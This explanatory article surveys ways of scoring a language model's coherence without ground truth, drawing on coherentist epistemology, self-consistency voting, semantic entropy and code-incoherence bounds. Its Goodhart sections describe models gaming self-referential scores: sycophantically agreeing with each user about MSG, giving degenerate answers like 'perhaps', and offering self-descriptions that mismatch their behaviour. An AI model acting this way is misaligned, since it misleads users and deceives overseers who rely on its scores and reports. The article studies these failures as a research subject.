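# Measuring a Model's Coherence Without Ground Truth, and the Problems of Self-Referential Interpretation Objectives

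## Background: scoring a model without an answer key

A coherence score measures how well a language model's answers, beliefs or labels fit together, whether or not any of them is correct. The fit can be logical, probabilistic, or a matter of how well they predict one another. Researchers use coherence scores when they lack ground truth, meaning a correct answer, or a fact about what a model does, established independently of the model. They use the scores to spot likely errors, label data, reward models in training, and train models to explain their own internal states.

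Many of the training schemes use self-referential objectives, in which the score comes from the model's own outputs, judgments or internal numbers, and nothing outside the model checks it. Such a score takes little effort to compute and can be used on an unlimited number of questions. But a set of answers can be perfectly coherent and entirely false, and training a model to raise the score may produce such answers.

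### Where ground truth is missing

People can easily check a sum or the name of a capital city, but they can't check the answers to some other questions. Nobody can yet grade a forecast for 2040, and a proof of several hundred pages may be so long that no qualified referee is willing to finish reading it.

Other questions have answers that people could check, but checking them is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when developers train a model hard against a stand-in for human judgment. Measuring this with real people would have required many labels, because the effects are small and the measurements numerous. They therefore replaced the human labellers with a large model and defined its judgments as correct. This is reasonable in an experiment, but a developer with real users has to find out what those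 users want and cannot simply define it.

Claims about a model's internal workings also lack an answer key. A language model turns input text into output text by computing on long lists of numbers. The list at a given layer and word position is called an activation. Activations hold what the model has computed so far, but people cannot easily read them, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. If someone claims that an activation represents a plan to end the next line on a rhyme, there is no correct translation to check the claim against. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) therefore train a system to put activations into words without supervision, meaning without a set of correct explanations to learn from.

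### How a model answers, and how training changes it

A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. The same question can therefore get different answers on different tries. For example, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered 4, 3, 3, 3 and 4 when asked five times to count the full stops in a short string of punctuation.

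Those five answers can be scored by adding up *p* log₂ *p* over the distinct answers, where *p* is each answer's share of the total. This sum is the negative of the entropy, a standard measure of spread. Five identical answers would score 0, the maximum. These five, with 3 at 60% and 4 at 40%, score about −0.97. The string contains five full stops, so every answer was wrong, but a model that said 3 all five times would still have earned the top score.

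In the usual notation, *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives output *y* to input *x*, where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Supervised fine-tuning uses pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and changes θ to make those outputs more probable. Reinforcement learning doesn't need desired outputs. The model generates an answer, a reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training algorithm changes θ to make high-scoring answers more probable.

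In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second model trained to predict what people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns against treating this as fine-tuning with a different formula. The model being trained samples from its current distribution of answers, and each update changes that distribution. After enough updates, the reward function has to score answers unlike those its developers anticipated.

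### The general form of a coherence score

Both kinds of training usually score one answer at a time. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for optimising consistency directly, point out that many faults only show when one compares several answers. Their basic tool is a consistency function, written φ: a rule that takes several input-output pairs of one model and returns a score for how well they agree. The coherence of the model on inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ is then the expected value

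$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_1),\, \ldots,\, y_n \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)}\big[\,\phi(x_1, \ldots, x_n, y_1, \ldots, y_n)\,\big].$$

The model answers every input, φ scores the whole set of answers, and the formula averages this score over many fresh sets of answers. The formula does not include the correct answers, although a particular φ may use them.

The simplest φ returns 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Pres and colleagues define consistency using two relations, one between inputs and one between outputs. φ returns −1 only when the inputs satisfy the first relation and the outputs do not satisfy the second.

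Their opening example concerns MSG (monosodium glutamate). One user suggests that MSG is safe and just adds flavour, and asks the model to agree. Another suggests that it is harmful. The model agrees with both, telling the first that MSG is totally safe and the second that it shouldn't be eaten in quantity. Each reply pleases its reader and could earn a high reward by itself, but together they show that the model's view of MSG changes with the user's. Here the relation between inputs is "the same question, with a different opinion implied", the relation between outputs is "the same meaning", and φ returns −1. The property being tested is semantic consistency, which means giving answers with the same meaning to questions with the same meaning.

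Suppose the model calls MSG safe in 90% of its replies to the first user and 20% of its replies to the second. Two independent replies, one to each user, then agree with probability 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so the average score is −0.74. If the model instead calls MSG safe 95% of the time to both users, agreement rises to about 0.905 and the score to about −0.095. A model that calls MSG *harmful* 95% of the time to both gets the same score. A model that is evenly split with both users scores −0.5, even though their opinions have no influence on it. This φ therefore penalises any inconsistency between replies, whether or not the users' opinions cause it, and a model can score well by consistently giving either answer.

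Pres and colleagues also consider statements that contradict each other, to which a consistent model must give opposite verdicts. In their example, a model learns that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan, and φ then requires it to reject the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. The learned statement is false, since four emperors have followed Meiji, but the model still gets full marks for rejecting the second claim.

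Someone or something also has to evaluate φ. For short answers, a program can compare strings of text. For replies like the two about MSG, Pres and colleagues suggest asking a language model whether they agree, because they consider judging consistency easier than producing it. That is plausible for two sentences about a food additive, but the judge's own mistakes then affect the score. If the judge is the model under test, it is scoring its own answers.

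### Answers against answers, descriptions against behaviour

The scores so far compare one answer with another. A second family compares what a model says about itself with what it does. For example, we can ask the model whether a user's opinion would change its advice on food safety, then ask it the two MSG questions and check whether its answers match what it said. *Self-CTRL* (2026) writes such a score as φ(*y*<sub>meta</sub>, *y*; *x*<sub>meta</sub>, *x*), where *x*<sub>meta</sub> is the question about the model, *y*<sub>meta</sub> is its self-description, and *x* and *y* are an ordinary input and output. The score is high if the description correctly predicts the behaviour. Training can fix a mismatch by correcting the description or by changing the behaviour to match it.

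The two families differ in what they can establish. Agreement between two answers about MSG doesn't show whether MSG is safe. But a self-description is a claim about the model, so anyone with access can run the model and its behaviour can serve as ground truth. Calibration (the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right) is a mixed case because the model describes itself, but checking the description requires knowing which answers were correct. Behaviour is weaker evidence when a self-description concerns causes, because two different internal processes can lead to the same reply. The description may then predict the reply while naming the wrong process. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it reports what produced the behaviour.

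Pres and colleagues use "self-consistency" to mean any agreement among a model's outputs, which covers both families. In an older and narrower sense, the term means sampling several answers to one question and taking the most frequent.

### Three uses of a score, and Goodhart's law

Researchers can use a coherence score to measure a fixed model, for instance to find the questions on which its answers vary. They can also use it to select among the model's outputs without changing its parameters, as the majority vote does, or to train the model to raise the score. Liang and colleagues similarly separate evaluating a model's outputs from using the result to update either the response or the model. Selection easily becomes training, for example when a developer keeps only the consistent answers and then fine-tunes the model on them. The model's own answers are then pseudo-labels, which are treated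 as correct during training.

A score is most likely to become unreliable when it is used in training, an effect known as Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing on monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance in 1997 (FORRT, *Goodhart's Law*). *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a tighter definition, in which a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. The size of the problem depends on how much optimisation power is applied to the proxy.

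*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small numerical example in which a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of its true acceptability (60%) and an irrelevant feature (40%) that the third answer has a lot of.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
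| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks sound as a measurement because it ranks the two common answers correctly and the third hardly ever turns up. Average acceptability is 0.743. If a program draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to about 0.84, because the program usually keeps the first answer. With a hundred draws, the third answer will probably appear, and the average falls to about 0.47. Training that maximizes the same score without restraint ends with the model giving the third answer every time, and the average is then 0.4.

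Selection applies this pressure slowly. Gao and colleagues express the distance between the original model and the result of picking the best of *n* answers as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, measured in nats. The distance is about 6 nats for a thousand answers and only about 10 for sixty thousand. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the model that the last step produced, so the movement accumulates. But distance is an imperfect guide to damage. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores. How much the score has been raised seems to matter more than the method, and training makes it easy to keep raising it.

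Papers disagree about whether the collapse always happens. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it "a structural guarantee" when the objective is a compressed version of what people want. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that it depends on how common extreme errors are. If extreme values of the true goal are more common than extreme errors in the proxy, optimising the proxy stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, it becomes useless and then harmful. The second account is more careful, but it isn't reassuring about coherence, where large errors are easy to produce because worthless outputs can earn the highest possible score.

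Three separate failures follow from this. Gaming is raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure, as when a model answers both MSG users with "it depends". Drift is gradual change in the model, or in the meaning of its score, because the scorer changes along with what it scores. For example, a model that grades its own essays may score long ones higher and higher, so that a 9 in the tenth round of training no longer means what it did in the first. The third failure is a self-description that scores well but doesn't match the model's behaviour. For example, a model says that users' opinions never sway it, and a judge finds this convincing, but the model keeps agreeing with every user.

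Pres and colleagues recommend combining a consistency score with an ordinary training objective tied to correct answers or outside rewards, to prevent what they call "trivial solutions". These are also called degenerate solutions, meaning output patterns that score perfectly on an objective while doing nothing it was meant to reward. For example, a model that answers every question with the word "perhaps" is perfectly consistent but useless. It gives the two MSG users the same reply, its answers have zero entropy when it is repeatedly asked to count the full stops, and it correctly predicts that its next word will be "perhaps".

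## Whether agreement among beliefs is evidence of truth

Agreement among beliefs is sometimes strong evidence that they are true. If two strangers separately name the same man as a thief, a detective has more reason to suspect him than if only one had. But agreement is sometimes worthless as evidence, as with a model that always answers "perhaps". Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge and justified belief, have tried to work out when agreement is evidence of truth.

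### Coherentism and its critics

Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with the person's other beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* (revised in 2025) distinguishes this from the view that coherence makes a belief true. Modern coherentists typically think that truth depends on the world, and many treat coherence as a sign of truth.

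Coherentism offers a way out of a regress of reasons. Suppose Lucy believes that she will pass tomorrow's exam because she has prepared well. She then needs a reason to believe that she has prepared well, a reason for that reason, and so on. Foundationalists end the chain with beliefs that need no support from other beliefs. In a 1985 book, Laurence BonJour argued instead that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and to a single belief only as part of that system, so it doesn't run along a chain. On his account, a coherent system is logically consistent and contains few beliefs that the rest make improbable. Its beliefs also support one another through many strong inferences, don't fall into unconnected groups, and leave few anomalies unexplained. BonJour said little about how to weigh these criteria against each other.

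Two objections are almost as old as the view. The isolation objection is that coherence is a relation among beliefs, so a system of beliefs could be highly coherent without any contact with the world. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that a well-composed novel is usually false but may be far more coherent than reality. The alternative systems objection is that for any coherent system there could be others that are equally coherent but incompatible with it. If a novelist changes who the murderer is in the last chapter and adjusts every clue to match, the two versions are equally coherent, but at most one could be true.

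Most leading coherentists respond by giving a special role to beliefs close to experience. For BonJour, these were "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which a person acquires without inference, such as the belief that it is raining when they look out of the window and see rain. This rules out the novel, but spontaneous beliefs may need some credibility of their own before their agreement is evidence of truth. If they do, coherence only strengthens support that comes from elsewhere, a position known as weak foundationalism. BonJour thought they don't, and based his case on an example about witnesses.

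### Two witnesses and ten suspects

In 1946, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the example of unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One such report may be weak evidence. But there are so many possible false stories that several witnesses are unlikely to tell the same one, so their agreement can make the story highly probable.

A small model shows how this works. There are ten suspects, each equally likely to be guilty. Each witness names the right person 60% of the time, and the errors fall evenly on the other nine. A witness therefore names Steve with probability 0.6 if he is guilty and 0.4/9 ≈ 0.044 if he is innocent. After one witness names him, the probability that he did it rises from 0.10 to 0.60. If a second, independent witness also names him, Bayes' theorem gives

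$$P(\text{Steve} \mid \text{both name him}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.6^2}{0.1 \times 0.6^2 + 0.9 \times (0.4/9)^2} \approx 0.95.$$

A third witness raises the probability to about 0.996. But if the second witness merely repeats the first, she would name Steve whether or not the first was right, so her report adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.60. The two reports have the same wording whether she is independent or copying, so we can't tell from their content whether the probability should be 0.95 or 0.60.

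The independence that matters here is conditional. Write *A* for "Steve did it" and *E*₁ and *E*₂ for the two reports. The reports are independent given the truth if

$$P(E_2 \mid E_1, A) = P(E_2 \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(E_2 \mid E_1, \neg A) = P(E_2 \mid \neg A).$$

In words, once we know whether Steve did it, hearing the first witness doesn't change what we expect from the second. If we don't know, the reports can still be correlated. In the model, hearing the first witness name Steve raises the probability that the second will name him too from 10% to about 38%, because it makes his guilt more likely.

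BonJour accepted that the witnesses must be independent but claimed that they need no individual credibility, which is false on the standard reading. A witness who picks a name at random is right 10% of the time and is equally likely to name Steve whether he is guilty or innocent. If two such witnesses, or a hundred, all name Steve, the probability that he is guilty stays at 10%. Olsson proved more generally that independent reports provide no evidence together if none of them provides any alone, extending an argument that Michael Huemer made in 1997 for witnesses who say the same thing.

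Anyone who heard a hundred strangers name the same man would stop believing that they were guessing, but could infer this only after assuming from the start that the strangers might know something. For a listener who assumed that, each report already had some credibility, so the example doesn't support BonJour's claim, though it may make the claim seem plausible.

Defenders of BonJour have questioned the standard reading. William Roche interprets him as requiring only that a claim have a probability of 0.5 after a single report of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this a non-standard account of what it means to lack credibility, and the arithmetic supports that view. With ten suspects, one such report would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, and two that agree would raise it to 0.90. Huemer later replaced both conditions with weaker ones and showed that agreement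 can raise the probability under them, though not that it must.

Lewis was also too optimistic in thinking that he could justify trust in memory in general by knowing only that each memory has *some* credibility, however small. Witnesses who are right 15% of the time have some credibility, but when two of them agree, Steve's probability rises only to 0.22. Olsson and Shogenji (2004) found in *Can we trust our memories?* that the strong link Lewis needed holds only under the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when nothing favours one over another.

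### Measuring coherence

Comparing the coherence of sets of beliefs requires a definition that allows for degrees. Lewis's definition is all-or-nothing and counts a set as coherent if each member is more probable given the rest. In Olsson's counterexample, all and only students like parties, all and only people in their eighties watch birds, and very few people in their eighties are students. The statements that a suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds then pass Lewis's test, because each follows from another. But the first two statements are rarely true of the same person as the last two.

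In 1999 Tomoji Shogenji proposed a measure that compares how often two statements are true together with how often they would be if they were unrelated. A rival, which David Glass and Olsson put forward separately in 2002, measures how far the two statements overlap:

$$C_{\text{Shogenji}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A)\,P(B)}, \qquad C_{\text{overlap}}(A,B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(A \text{ or } B)}.$$

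Shogenji's measure is 1 for unrelated statements, higher if they support each other and lower if they conflict. The overlap measure runs from 0, for statements that can't both be true, to 1, for statements that always stand or fall together. With the ten suspects, they give these values:

| First witness says it was | Second witness says it was | Probability that both are true | Shogenji | Overlap |
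|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve | Steve | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, Martin or David | 0.3 | 3.33 | 1 |
| Steve | Steve or Martin | 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Steve, Martin or David | Steve, John or James | 0.1 | 1.11 | 0.2 |

The measures rank the second and third pairs in opposite orders. Olsson suggests that overlap reflects how fully the witnesses agree, while Shogenji's measure reflects how striking their agreement is. It is more striking for two people to agree on one name out of ten than on a list of three. Other measures exist, including one by Branden Fitelson that averages the support among all the subsets of a set. Stephan Hartmann and Borut Trpin note in *Why Coherence Matters* that the proposed measures can give fundamentally different assessments, and philosophers have not settled on one.

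### Adding beliefs to a set

A coherence measure is truth-conducive if a more coherent set of beliefs is always more likely to be true. The first two rows of the table are a problem for Shogenji's measure, because the more coherent pair is less probable. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that the problem is general. *On Behalf of the Coherentist* (Merricks 1995) quotes their example of a detective who has strong evidence, including several eyewitnesses, that a Mr Dunnit committed a murder. Another credible witness reports seeing him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Adding the belief that he has a twin makes the set more coherent, because it explains the conflicting testimony. But it is also one more claim that could be false, so the probability that *all* her beliefs are true goes down.

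Suppose that Tweety, the subject of a stock example, is equally likely to be any of 100 animals. Fifty are birds, of which five can't fly, and four of those five are penguins. Of the fifty other animals, forty-five can't fly. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety can't fly" then fit together badly, with a Shogenji score of 0.05/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" raises the score to 0.04/(0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04) = 4, but lowers the probability that all the statements are true from 0.05 to 0.04. The overlap measure also falls, from 0.053 to 0.042. Adding a statement can never raise this measure, which some philosophers regard as a defect because an added explanation should be able to make a story more coherent.

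Merricks replies that Klein and Warfield set the wrong test. People want true beliefs, and the easiest way to keep a whole system free of falsehood is to believe almost nothing. He argues that we should instead ask how likely particular beliefs are to be true. Learning of the twin makes it more likely that Dunnit is guilty, and makes none of the detective's earlier beliefs less likely. This answers the example well, but it doesn't establish that coherence is what makes Dunnit's guilt more likely. Shogenji also evaluates beliefs one at a time, and concludes that coherence by itself has no bearing on whether they are true.

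Before reaching that view, Shogenji tried a different repair. He contrasted a person with a few vague beliefs, such as that some rocks are heavier than others, with the whole of medical science. The vague beliefs are almost certainly all true but have little to do with each other, while medical science is highly coherent and almost certainly contains errors. To make such comparisons fair, he proposed restricting them to sets whose individual probabilities have the same product. More coherence then does mean a higher joint probability. But his measure of coherence is the joint probability divided by that product, so this follows from the definition. Olsson (2001), in *Why Coherence is not Truth-conducive*, compares this restriction to studying how lifestyle affects blood pressure while requiring everyone to eat the same diet.

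The most damaging reply is that Klein and Warfield calculated the wrong probability, because they left out the detective's evidence for the propositions. Charles Cross made a related point in *Coherence and truth conducive justification* (1999), which was that BonJour's claim concerned beliefs an actual person holds, in a system that stays coherent over time and keeps taking in observations. Luc Bovens and Olsson showed in 2002 that, given the reports, a larger and more coherent set can be more probable than the smaller one.

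The Tweety example works this way if three people independently supply the three statements and each is ten times as likely to make the report if it is true as if it is false. With two reports, the probability that both are true is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.90 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.1^2} \approx 0.36.$$

The 0.90 is the prior probability that exactly one statement is false, and the last 0.05 is the prior probability that both are. The third report, about the penguin, more than doubles the probability that every statement in the set is true, to about 0.80, even though it adds a claim that could be false.

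### The impossibility results

Two separate proofs show that no useful measure of coherence can guarantee that, given the sources' reports, the more coherent set of claims is the more probable one. This holds even if all the sources are independent, each has some credibility, and we compare only sets reported by equally reliable sources.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove that four assumptions can't all hold:

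- **Separability:** the more coherent a set of reports is, the more justified we are in believing it, other things being equal.
- **Holism:** coherence applies to sets of any size.
- **Ordering:** for any two sets, one is at least as coherent as the other.
- **Probabilism:** coherence depends only on the probabilities of the statements in the set and their combinations.

Their proof uses a general version of the Tweety calculation. Let *aᵢ* be the prior probability that exactly *i* of the *n* statements are false, and *x* the probability that a source makes its report if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true. Then

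$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{all reports}) = \frac{a_0}{a_0 + a_1x + a_2x^2 + \cdots + a_nx^n}.$$

Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of three statements, each with a 5% prior probability of being entirely true. In the first set, the probabilities of exactly one, two and three false statements are 30%, 10% and 55%. In the second, they are 20%, 70% and 5%. With good sources (*x* = 0.1), the second set is more probable after the reports, at 0.65 against 0.61. With poorer sources (*x* = 0.5), the first is more probable, at 0.17 against 0.15. Good sources seldom make two mistakes together, so the main risk is a single false statement, which is more likely in the first set. Poorer sources make double mistakes more often, and two false statements are much more likely in the second set. A coherence measure that ignores the sources must rank the sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong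 in one of them.

Bovens and Hartmann think Ordering is the weakest of the four assumptions, because some sets may not be comparable. Olsson objects that a measure could rank such sets as equally coherent instead. This works on his definition of truth-conduciveness, which sets no condition on equally coherent sets, but not on theirs, which requires them to be equally probable.

Olsson's own theorem, in Olsson (2005), in *The Impossibility of Coherence*, needs only two independent witnesses who make the same statement. Each is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or completely unreliable, and nobody knows which. An unreliable witness makes the statement with a probability equal to its prior probability *h*, whether or not it is true. After both reports, the probability of the statement is

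$$\frac{\big(h + r(1-h)\big)^2}{h + r^2(1-h)}.$$

In the first two rows of the table, two witnesses agree on Steve (*h* = 0.1) or on a list of three suspects (*h* = 0.3). If *r* is 0.5, the probabilities that these claims are true are 0.93 and 0.89, so the more striking agreement, on Steve, is more credible, as Shogenji's measure suggests. If *r* is 0.1, the probabilities are 0.33 and 0.45, so the agreement on the list is more credible. Agreement on an improbable claim suggests that the witnesses are reliable, but when reliable witnesses are rare enough, this doesn't make up for the claim's low starting probability.

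The theorem covers every informative measure, meaning one whose score for two identical statements can change with their prior probability. The overlap measure is exempt because it always gives identical statements a score of 1, but for the same reason it can't help anyone choose between one pair of identical statements and another. It can also give clearly better evidence a lower score. If two people both report that a die landed on one, their reports have an overlap of 1. If 99 people say "one" and another says "one or two", the overlap is only 0.5.

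The two proofs refute only the claim that more coherence always means a higher probability. Staffan Angere's computer simulations suggest that, for almost all the established measures, it does in most cases. Incoherence is also often a good reason to revise one's beliefs. Critics have also attacked the proofs' assumptions. Huemer rejects the standard definition of independence, while Wouter Meijs and Igor Douven set out several ways to resist both results in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007). One is to hold more things equal when comparing sets of beliefs, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doing this often enough would make coherence truth-conducive by definition.

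In the model Shogenji (2007) presents in *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, higher coherence goes with a higher probability of truth only because it indicates that the individual pieces of evidence are stronger. On this account, a coherence score can be a useful clue, but only through what it indicates about the sources.

### Partial dependence and shared mistakes

Real witnesses are usually only partly independent. In the ten-suspect model, if the second witness copies the first 10% of the time and otherwise judges for herself, the probability that Steve is guilty when both name him falls from 0.95 to 0.87. If she copies half the time, it falls to 0.70. Even a little copying weakens the evidence considerably because independent witnesses so rarely agree on an innocent suspect.

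Witnesses can also make the same mistake without talking to each other. Suppose that Martin looks like a criminal, so that whenever he is innocent, every mistaken witness names him. Each witness is still right 60% of the time, and their reports are still independent given the truth. But if two witnesses name Martin, the probability that he is guilty is only 0.20, because a witness is just 1.5 times as likely to name him if he is guilty as if he is innocent. The ratio for Steve in the original model was 13.5. The value of agreement therefore depends on how credible each source is on the particular claim, and a source with a good average record can be less reliable on that claim.

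Twenty independent witnesses who all named Martin would overcome this prejudice and make his guilt nearly certain, since twenty people seldom make the same mistake independently. But if they all named him because the thief was wearing a coat like his, one cause would explain all twenty reports, and the last nineteen would add nothing to the first. For this reason, Bovens and Hartmann treat sources that act in unison as a single source. Repeated answers from one language model may be more like the reports based on the coat, because each answer is sampled separately but all of them come from the same parameters.

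## Agreement among sampled answers as a sign of error

Agreement among ten answers from one language model is weaker evidence that they are correct than agreement among ten independent sources. But if the answers conflict, at least one must be false. Researchers have sampled models repeatedly both to choose better answers and to flag answers that are likely to be wrong.

### Voting over sampled answers

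Wang et al. (2023), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, a paper first released in 2022, introduced the majority vote known as self-consistency. It builds on chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Earlier work took the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), which produces a single chain of reasoning. Wang et al. sampled many chains and kept the most frequent final answer:

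$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a].$$

Here *aᵢ* is the final answer of the *i*-th chain, and the sum counts how many of the *N* chains end in answer *a*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Wang et al. report smaller gains on other tests, down to 3.9 points on ARC-challenge.

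The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an intuition for why agreement among sampled answers suggests they are correct. Several lines of reasoning can lead to the correct answer, while faulty reasoning tends to lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of fourteen wrong answers 5% of the time. A single sample is usually wrong, but the most common answer among many samples will almost always be right.

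Voting hurts accuracy when many of the errors are the same wrong answer. If each sample has a 30% chance of being right and a 40% chance of being one particular wrong answer, the right answer wins only about 22% of 40-sample votes and less than 1% of 400-sample votes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* claims that accuracy always improves with more samples, but this is false for any question where the model's most common answer is wrong.

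Some developers also use the majority answer as a reward in training.

### Semantic entropy

Votes are easy to count when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters, but harder to count when the answers are sentences, because two sentences can mean the same thing in different words. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples several free-text responses to the same prompt and treats inconsistencies between them as signs of error.

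Counting words can reveal inconsistencies and takes little computation. A module of *SelfCheck-Eval*, a later framework, estimates each word's probability from its frequency across the sampled responses and gives rare words a high score. If a biography says that a chemist was born in Lyon and the other samples name other cities, "Lyon" gets a high score. But word counts can miss a contradiction, because "she was born in Lyon" and "she was not born in Lyon" share nearly all their words.

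Semantic entropy compares answers by meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced the method. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it to detect confabulations in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024). They define confabulations as fluent claims that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

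The method has three steps:

1. **Sample.** The model answers the same question several times, usually ten. Only the random seed changes.
2. **Group.** A second model judges whether each answer entails the other, given the question. If both entailments hold, the answers go in the same group. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together as answers to a question about France's capital.
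3. **Compute.** The score is the entropy over the groups, where *P*(*c* | *x*) is the probability that an answer to question *x* falls in group *c*:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x)\,\ln P(c \mid x).$$

The standard version estimates these probabilities from the model's token probabilities. A discrete version uses each group's share of the answers, so it works even when only the model's text is available. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed similarly.

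Suppose we ask a model when a bridge opened, and six answers say 1932, three say 1923 and one says 1930. The discrete score is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90 \text{ nats}.$$

Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten that all differ in meaning would score about 2.30. Without the grouping step, ten different ways of saying "1932" would also score 2.30. The score for the bridge stays at 0.90 whichever of the three dates is right.

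Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, and checked the answers against reference answers. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping, 0.698 for asking the model for the probability that its own answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on labelled examples of right and wrong answers.

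The method also worked on longer texts. GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people with little online coverage, and the researchers labelled 150 claims from them as true or false. They turned each claim into questions, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and computed the entropy over these answers and the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

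The grouping step can fail. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation. Disagreement among free-text answers is therefore only a sign of error, because the judge may separate answers that don't conflict.

Farquhar and colleagues also say that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data. Their tests counted such mistakes as failures to detect an error, so 0.790 probably understates how well the method finds confabulations. But the mistakes it misses still matter to a user who wants to avoid all false answers.

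These results come from models released in 2023 and don't show how much of a current model's error is arbitrary. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) argued that semantic entropy lacked a proper theoretical grounding and supplied one. It also reported better detection from steering the samples towards different meanings. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* cites Farquhar and colleagues' results and recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in hospitals. That gate would let through any dangerous advice that a model gives consistently.

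One experiment suggests that sampling isn't always the best way to detect inconsistency. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026), in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, tried to predict how accurate 11 models were in 14 language varieties, mostly Turkic, without labelled answers in the language being tested. When a signal such as entropy came from a single greedy answer, its variation across questions predicted accuracy better than its average did. Measures based on sampling showed no such pattern. The best combination of three features explained 75% of the variation in accuracy, though one of the three was the model's score on English and Russian benchmarks, which need answer keys.

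### Comparing programs by running them

Computer programs avoid the problem of judging meaning, because we can run two programs on the same input and compare the outputs. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, adapt SelfCheckGPT's approach to code in this way. They define two probabilities for a programming task. Π₁ and Π₂ are programs sampled independently from the model, *X* is a random input, and *f*\* is the correct function:

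$$E = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq f^*(X)\big), \qquad I = P\big(\Pi_1(X) \neq \Pi_2(X)\big).$$

*E* is the error and *I* is the incoherence. Estimating *E* requires a correct program, but estimating *I* does not. Their theorem is that

$$I \leq 2E, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad E \geq I/2.$$

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025), a longer version of the paper, gives the proof. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong. The probability that they differ is therefore at most the sum of their probabilities of being wrong, which is 2*E*. The same bound holds if we count two programs as different whenever they differ on at least one possible input.

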